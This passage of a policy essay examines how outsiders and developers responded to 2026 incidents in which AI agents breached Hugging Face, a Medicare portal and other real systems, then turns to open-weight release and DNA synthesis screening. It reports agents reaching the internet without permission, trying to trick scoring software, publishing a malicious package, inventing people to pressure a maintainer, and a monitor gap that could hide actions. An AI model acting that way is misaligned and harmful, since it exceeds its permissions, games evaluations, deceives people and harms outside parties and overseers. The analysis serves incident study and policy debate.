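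OpenAI didn't know the source of the attack either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July set off an investigation, and the next day OpenAI found that it was responsible. When OpenAI (2026) admitted this on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

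People inside OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after agents crashed an internal service, but its leaders didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the service and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The first people to notice did so about six weeks before the attack, but the response failed at the second of the four steps, deciding what the signs meant.

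The Australian response was slower. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending couldn't get some of the data it was looking for, so it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and read program files and settings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, just before a weekend. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute, after someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute.

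Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also quotes him as saying that the company should have told people sooner, even with partial information.

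The Medicare portal went offline 88 days after an OpenAI agent breached it. As far as anyone knows, the delay did little damage, because the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names rather than patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". An intruder who found a similar hole in a more sensitive system could have used it for nearly three months.

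Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests only because OpenAI had admitted finding a problem. It began checking 141,006 test runs two days after that admission and had found three break-ins by the following day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of an exercise. The two victims Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed anything.

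In one of these incidents, though, an outsider responded very quickly. A Claude model had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. For that company, the harm time was shorter than PyPI's response time.

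The last case comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with internet access allowed and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

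The maintainer refused. Lasse Collin faced the same kind of pressure over XZ Utils, but Jia Tan's campaign took years and the agent's took at most a few days. Elsewhere, a member of the public who suspected some code was malicious opened it in a sealed environment where it could do no harm. But AISI found out through its own monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving its systems. It admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

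Outsiders did well when the agents' activity was conspicuous or needed a person's approval, and badly when an agent read files without attracting attention. Even this may overstate how well they did. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and nobody has published how many of those organisations already knew.

### What only the developers could do

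Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own servers, but not who had sent them or why. OpenAI held the rest of the record, including the agents' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

OpenAI gave about 1,300 of these transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two American groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The two groups found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. According to Forlini, they also found that the agents could already produce the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This corrected press reports and OpenAI's first statement, which said the agents were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI's own account adds that the scoring software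 in use didn't perform the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack gained them nothing.

This is a good argument for letting outsiders read the logs. But OpenAI invited METR and Redwood and limited their work to 7–13 July, so the missed warnings in May were outside their scope. The wider search for other incidents is also far beyond what volunteers could do. OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

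Only OpenAI could stop its own agents at the source. It encrypted the research model that had led the attack and restricted access to it. In August it paused part of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

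Nobody outside OpenAI can say with much confidence whether that was the right moment. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood published an earlier pilot review, which had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

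The developers have this control because the models run on computers they own or rent, and nobody else has a password or a legal right to enter. The technology doesn't require this arrangement. Governments gave nuclear inspectors the right to enter plants and read their records, and they could grant similar access to these computers.

Australia is considering a more modest rule that would make companies report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome one. Such a rule could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach internally and sending its email. It wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach.

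OpenAI has tried to shorten the first two steps of its response. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. When a severe alert arrives, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

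The attack also accidentally tested David Brin's idea that AI systems should hold one another accountable. Some agents called the attack unethical, declined to take part or even took steps to stop private data from being copied. One agent hesitated because it hadn't been asked to attack an outside company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". About 700 of 1,200 agents joined in, and the dissenters didn't prevent much. Brin could fairly reply that he had rivals in mind, whereas these agents were mostly copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

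### Ways for outsiders to raise the alarm

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a typical entry, contains a short AI-written summary, an explanation of why the event counts as an incident, and a warning not to treat any of it as the organisation's official view. The AI Incident Database, a separate project begun in 2020, takes submissions from the public. These collections help researchers see which kinds of failure recur. They give little early warning, because the monitor could list the Claude break-ins only after Anthropic announced them.

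People can report flaws in AI models before those flaws cause harm. In 2023, researchers found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a custom borrowed from ordinary software. But many AI companies had no clear place to send such a report, and they could use their terms of service against the person who sent it.

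*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and more than 30 co-authors, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and rules for doing the research responsibly. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of problems and promise not to sue or ban people who follow the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer it might concern, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Software maintainers already use a similar system of CVE numbers and coordinated disclosure.

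The comparison has limits. A programmer can often fix a flaw in curl by changing a few lines, but a developer may have to retrain a model, and the same trick may still work when reworded. AI companies could also get more reports than their staff can read, as Daniel Stenberg did, though they can better afford to hire more people. And outsiders can test only the models they can use. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so even a perfect reporting system would have received no outside reports about it.

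The remaining people who could warn the public are the companies' own employees. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to do so. OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, but stopped after the press found out. California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines these incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and the risk of catastrophe, so it may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

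The companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents mention no whistleblower. A whistleblower law helps when employees understand a danger and their bosses want it kept quiet. At OpenAI in May, by the company's account, a team saw something odd, but the people who could have acted on it never learned its significance. Clearer rules about who must tell whom, which OpenAI says it is now writing, would probably have helped more than a whistleblower law.

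### Releasing the weights

When Hugging Face's staff began to analyse the attack, they sent the records to leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

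GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run or change the model. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the records were never sent outside the company.

This incident illustrates the case for wide release, because a defender had a capable tool when it needed one and didn't have to ask permission. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a commercial interest in that view, since his business hosts open models, but he was also speaking just after an attack on his company. Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later added the company to its restricted programme for cyber defenders, and such access could also have solved the problem if anyone had arranged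 it before the attack.

Supporters of release also argue that researchers can study the internal workings of an open model, while the owner of a closed model mostly controls what they can see. They add that if only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies decide who may use them and for what.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much more harm someone could do with an open model than with a search engine, a closed model or other tools they already have. Most of the misuse research they reviewed hadn't made that comparison. A US government report the same year reached a similar conclusion and recommended watching open models closely without restricting them yet.

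One argument against freely downloadable models is that nobody can recall them after release. OpenAI could restrict access to its prototype within days of learning what the prototype had done. If it had published the weights in June, thousands of people might have had copies by then. Linux distributors withdrew the tainted versions of XZ Utils, and most users were happy to delete them, but someone who wants a dangerous model has no reason to delete it.

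Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200. Much of a commercial model's protection also lies outside its weights. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the July test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A company can require that setup for its own customers, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave it out.

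One sturdier option is for developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In a 2025 study, the research group EleutherAI and AISI found that this made a model much harder to retrain for dangerous biology. It is less clear how this would work for hacking, which relies largely on skills that any good programmer has.

Supporters of openness can point out that every agent in the table came from a closed model at a company that takes pride in its caution, and that keeping the weights secret did not contain the agents. This is a fair criticism of the companies but a weaker argument for release, since all the remedies that worked at the source depended on someone still controlling the model. The right question seems to be how much risk a release adds beyond that of models already available (its marginal risk), and the answer changes over time. A new open model that only matches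 several others adds little risk, but the first one that lets anybody do what OpenAI's prototype did in July would add a lot.

### The lag as time to prepare

How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and measures how long it takes an open model to match a leading closed model's score. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The comparison by country is relevant because the strongest open-weight models have lately been mostly Chinese, while the leading American models have been closed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the gap between open and closed models at four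 to eight months.

All these figures are averages over general ability. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, so the real lag may be longer, and the lag for a particular skill such as hacking may be quite different. Large models also need expensive hardware, so it takes some time after a model is released for download before anyone can run it. OpenAI warned in August that other companies' models, including open ones, would "soon" be as capable as those in the Hugging Face attack.

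Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should treat the first appearance of a new AI capability as a warning and build defences before it spreads. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach a capability spends a fortune on it, but chips and methods improve, the cost falls, and after a while many others can do the same. To stop the spread for good, a government would have to watch more and more people using cheaper and cheaper computers, which would be intrusive and unlikely to work.

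The value of the buffer depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose a closed model finds a set of software flaws, the fixes are ready on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install them every 55 days, roughly the rate Verizon found. The last column shows how many systems are still exposed when an equally skilled open model arrives.

| Length of the buffer | Basis | Systems still exposed at the end |
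|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 32% |
| 4 months | AISI, low end | 22% |
| 7 months | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7% |
| 8 months | AISI, high end | 5% |

A few months make a large difference. But fixes are rarely ready on the first day, as the backlog from Anthropic's scanning project shows, so the true shares would be much higher.

A harder problem is that people have to know the buffer has started. OpenAI began training the prototype and its relatives in May and June for internal research, with no plan to release them. On 21 July the public learned what these models could do, because they had attacked somebody. If the agents had stayed inside their test, the buffer would have been running out while nobody outside OpenAI prepared. Toner's approach therefore seems to need at least one firm rule, that developers must disclose dangerous capabilities soon after finding them,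 even though it is often taken as an alternative to regulation.

### Resilience, pacing and openness

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. That would leave time to adapt. They also doubt that anyone can make a model refuse all harmful requests, because the harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email, for example, could be an advertisement or the start of a fraud. So they favour defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and well-maintained software.

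They prefer resilience to restriction, much as Wildavsky did. They argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands would require nearly every country to cooperate, and would fail once a single developer defected. They say it would also create single points of failure and leave fewer people working on defences. They still want governments to gather evidence about risks, protect people who report problems and strengthen the institutions that would have to cope.

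The incidents of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Claude got into its victims' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". Ordinary security would have stopped much of this, whether the attacker was a person or an AI. OpenAI and AISI have since made the sort of unglamorous engineering changes that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as tighter network limits and live monitoring.

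The attack on Hugging Face fits their argument less well. The agents used previously unknown flaws, so good maintenance alone wouldn't have kept them out. More importantly, slow adoption protected no one, because the model reached other people's computers while it was still a research prototype that nobody had adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about how slowly AI will change offices and hospitals, but that has little bearing on accidents during development.

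Others want to slow development itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading company stopped. In August 2026 OpenAI accepted a version of the idea. It called the July attack a "warning shot" and said it had to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". Its reasoning is that monitors and secure test environments take time to build, and that in July the agents had outpaced them.

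One company's pause doesn't bind its competitors, so developers of open-weight models could keep working while OpenAI held back its largest training run. A pause can therefore delay the next dangerous capability but also shorten the buffer that follows it. People who favour pacing usually answer that, for this reason, the same rule should bind everyone. That would require a way to check compliance, as the nuclear treaty has, and the dispute over OpenAI's unverified patches suggests how much work checking would take.

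Opponents of restriction think it is counterproductive. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter that if AI is widely deployed, large institutions can use it to check the power of smaller bad actors, and that closed models would leave power with a few companies and their governments. Delangue favors broad access "for every defender, everywhere", while the programmer Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular.

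Zuckerberg's argument works for Meta, which has thousands of engineers and can use a better model to improve its defences within days. A small hospital or an unpaid software maintainer can download the same model but has nobody to act on what the model finds, and an attacker needs only one of them to fall behind. Restricting access gives the hospital more time but doesn't give it any engineers.

OpenAI's September pause shows that time achieves little unless somebody uses it. While testing its defences, the company found a serious flaw in Brotli, a free compression tool used in much of the software that runs websites. A Brotli developer had corrected the underlying mistake in the public source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem. But the project hadn't released a new version, so almost nobody had the fix for about eight months.

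## Engineered pathogens and synthetic DNA

Critics of distributed response often bring up engineered pathogens, which are viruses or bacteria altered or built in a laboratory, because protecting people from them takes longer than fixing software. Users of Brotli could protect themselves by installing a new version. The closest equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine, which takes months to develop and then has to reach billions of people while the virus spreads.

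Nobody is known to have started a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, so the evidence on speed has to come from other outbreaks, mainly COVID-19. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory accident, but responders had the same amount of time to act either way.

### Who was fast in 2020

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned other doctors in a private chat group about patients who seemed to have SARS, a disease that had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The police reprimanded him four days later. Chinese government laboratories sequenced the new virus's genome in the first days of January, but officials had told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had its own sequence by 5 January, and on 11 January his colleague Edward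 Holmes, at the University of Sydney, posted it on a public website. The authorities released official sequences the next day and ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

Scientists anywhere could now work on the virus without a sample. By 13 January the World Health Organization (WHO) had published a Berlin laboratory's instructions for a test, and the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. As at Fukushima, officials had the crucial information early, but other people published it sooner.

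In early 2020 the Seattle Flu Study was already collecting nasal swabs from local people with coughs and fevers. Its researchers, including the infectious-disease doctor Helen Chu, asked to test the swabs for the new coronavirus. Officials refused, because the participants had agreed only to flu research and the laboratory wasn't certified to diagnose patients. On 25 February the researchers began testing anyway. Within days they found the virus in a teenager who hadn't travelled abroad, which meant it was spreading locally. Regulators later told them to stop until the laboratory was certified.

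Those rules are meant to prevent wrong diagnoses, which can hurt people. But the federal government's own test kits were faulty, and until 29 February its rules kept most other laboratories from using tests they had developed. South Korea's government asked companies for tests on 27 January and approved the first one on 4 February, so central control didn't make the American delay unavoidable.

Volunteers also quickly made protective equipment. Open Source Medical Supplies, a network that shared designs, counted about 48 million items made by volunteers and small workshops in 86 countries by the end of 2020. Many were cloth masks and plastic face shields. Hospitals' worst shortage was of medical respirators. Few volunteers could make these because they need special filter material and testing, so hospitals still depended on factories for them.

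The vaccines depended on central government funding. The American government gave Moderna about $2.5 billion for development and advance orders. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but its partner BioNTech had German government support, and the American government ordered 100 million doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after Holmes posted the sequence. One modelling study estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, far more than anyone could attribute to the face shields.

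Individuals and small groups were therefore faster at noticing the danger, sharing information and making simple equipment. Governments and large companies were faster at supplying the most important remedy, which probably nobody else could have supplied.

### A hundred days of doubling

In 2021 the G7 group of rich countries backed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat, less than a third of the time it took in 2020. A simple calculation shows why even that might be too slow. Suppose health officials recognise the threat when 100 people are infected, and that infections double every five days with nothing to slow them. Then

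infections after t days = 100 × 2^(t/5).

| Day | Doublings | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 10 | 102,400 |
| 75 | 15 | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 20 | 105 million |

Half of all the infections occur in the last five days. If the vaccine were ready ten days earlier, there would be 26 million infections instead of 105 million. Recognising the threat at 25 infections instead of 100 would have the same effect, because the response would start two doublings, or ten days, earlier. People like Chu and Li matter most for this early recognition.

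Five days is a plausible doubling time, since early estimates for COVID-19 ranged from about two to seven days. But the model leaves out almost everything that slows an epidemic. People who recover usually have some immunity, at least for a while. Frightened people stay at home, and governments close schools and borders. Some outbreaks die out by chance. If the formula held indefinitely, infections would exceed the world's population around day 131, so the model can only describe the early stage of an epidemic.

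The calculation also leaves out factors that would make the outcome worse. People still have to be vaccinated once a vaccine is ready, and after Britain's first authorisation it took about eleven months for half the world's people to receive a dose. An attacker could release a pathogen in several cities at once, or choose one that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. The calculation counts infections rather than deaths, the number of which depends on the disease.

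Even so, the calculation shows that a highly effective vaccine available on day 100 could come too late for a great many people. The alternatives are to stop someone from making the pathogen or to slow its spread with measures already in place.

### Scientists who held back

Biologists have sometimes tried to prevent harm without waiting for governments. In 1971, after another scientist raised concerns, the American biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment of his that would have combined genes from different organisms. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments of this kind until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

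About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, confine the riskiest work to the most secure laboratories, and keep some experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976, but they bound only the institutions it funded. The feared accidents didn't happen, and the agency relaxed the rules over the following years.

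Asilomar is a good example of a distributed response that came before the harm. It was also an easy case in some ways, because few laboratories had the necessary skills, their leaders knew one another, and the pause delayed their work by only some months. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting provides little evidence about people who want to cause harm.

One team at the University of Alberta, working with the American company Tonix, went ahead and built horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global vaccination campaign wiped it out. The researchers told a WHO committee about their work in 2016 and published it in the journal *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

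The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine and argued that governments needed to know that such work was possible. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed and that the paper made it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. Two journals rejected the paper before a third published it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone takes a harmful step grows with the number of people who can take it alone. The critics seem to have had the better argument, because nobody can withdraw a published method and the team could have warned governments privately.

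Governments have since become stricter about this kind of research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes American rules from July 2026 that restrict some research abroad as well as "dangerous gain-of-function" work, roughly experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The restrictions are based on an experiment's possible consequences rather than a short list of pathogens. However, American rules would probably not have stopped the horsepox team, because it worked in Canada.

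Scientists gave a much earlier warning about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and they asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

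Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Some chemists worried that restrictions would spread to individual mirror molecules, which could be used to make longer-lasting drugs. The scientists who issued the warning support that research and object only to creating living mirror organisms, but the two kinds of work share many early steps, so it is hard to decide where restrictions should begin.

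In this case, the people who could have created the danger noticed it themselves and spoke up perhaps ten years before it could arise. A distributed response can hardly go better. But their appeal, like the 1974 letter, binds nobody, and researchers will have to keep heeding it as the techniques become cheaper and more people learn them.

### Checking DNA orders

A person who ignores such appeals may still need to buy DNA. Customers send a supplier a sequence as a text file, and the supplier makes the DNA and mails it. Almost all of this trade is harmless, since laboratories use synthetic DNA for work ranging from cancer research to brewing. Suppliers are biology's closest equivalent to the few plants that nuclear inspectors monitor, though DNA is far easier to copy or move than uranium.

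Screening covers both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a trained person reviews any match. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. Several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to screen by common rules, before the law required them to. Its members have estimated that they supply about 80 per cent of the market, but a customer they refuse can try a supplier outside the consortium.

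A test published in 2024 suggests that suppliers screened DNA orders poorly. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The parts were harmless on their own, so the result doesn't mean the researchers were close to having a weapon. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, so it may miss a pattern that would be obvious to anyone who could see every supplier's orders.

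Newer technology creates two other gaps. Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it, and AI can redesign proteins so that their sequences no longer resemble the ones suppliers screen for. A 2025 study in *Science* found that some redesigned sequences got past the suppliers' software in computer tests, although the researchers didn't show that the proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. This coordinated disclosure, a practice also used in software, worked because the researchers could privately reach the few companies that write the screening tools.

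Joshua Monrad, Janika and Tessa of Sentinel Bio, which funds work against pandemics, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). They want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy to buy for legitimate users. They also want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't tell which suppliers are careless. Open-source programmers, by contrast, usually publish flaws so that everyone can fix them. A public list of careless suppliers would shame them into improving, but until they did, it would also show criminals where to buy.

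### The law in late 2026

American policy on screening has changed several times. The government first issued voluntary advice in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House science office (OSTP) then released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to the health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

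The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Companies had spent much of that time guessing. A stricter standard was due on 13 October, requiring companies to catch sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance eleven days before that date. Garreau's impatience with slow institutions is fair here.

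The new policy is considerably tougher than the old one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, sets out the details in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
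- verify their customers and report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

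Its main weakness, like that of the 1976 rules, is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who can still buy from any supplier. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everybody, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) retells interviews by *Science* with specialists who cautiously praised the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, for which manufacturers are only encouraged to offer trade-ins. She added that people can modify existing organisms without ordering a whole genome. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who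 took part in the 1918 influenza test, thought the policy would make misuse harder but wanted suppliers to screen all their customers.

Congress could require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for this screening, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains. The House has a similar bill, and neither had passed by mid-November. Major American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, since careful companies now compete with others that save money by skipping the checks.

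The European Union had no binding law on screening either. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act consisting of a regulation and a directive. The regulation would require suppliers to check orders and customers. Member states agreed their position on the directive in June 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* describes only changes to the rules on modified microbes and organ processing. In October an Austrian parliamentary committee was still discussing the act as a proposal. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austria's provinces feared losing powers to the Commission. Britain's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary.

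American screening rules may also change what suppliers in other countries do. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only in its own country has no such incentive.

### What AI changes

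Making a pathogen takes more than instructions. It also takes laboratory practice and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. One fear is that AI could supply this knowledge to people who have never worked in a laboratory.

The research group Active Site tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of harmless tasks related to virus research. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main set of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

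This is only partly reassuring. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on its main outcome. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of 2025 may therefore have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances of success.

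The research groups SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. If bad advice contributed to the poor result, newer models may already give less of it. Better models might not help much if the novices failed only because they lacked hands-on practice. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

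AI is also becoming more useful to experts. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. Earlier that year OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to an automated laboratory, where it cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40 per cent, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

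Developers decide for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model could speed up what a capable group can already do without making a new kind of weapon possible. But the company's conclusion depends heavily on where it draws that line, and outsiders can't easily check its judgement. The trial doesn't resolve this either, because it tested beginners rather than well-resourced groups.

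A DNA sequence designed with AI can't hurt anyone until it is physically made, so worry about AI has strengthened the case for screening DNA orders. In June 2026 the heads of major AI companies joined biologists, former officials and critics of the AI industry in asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls this a rare point of agreement. The requirement would also suit the AI companies because others would bear most of the cost.

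### Masks, air and sewage

Supporters of distributed response can reply that defence doesn't have to wait for a vaccine. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but calls it only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Other measures work against any respiratory germ, even an unidentified one. They don't have to be perfect, and millions of people and building owners can adopt them separately.

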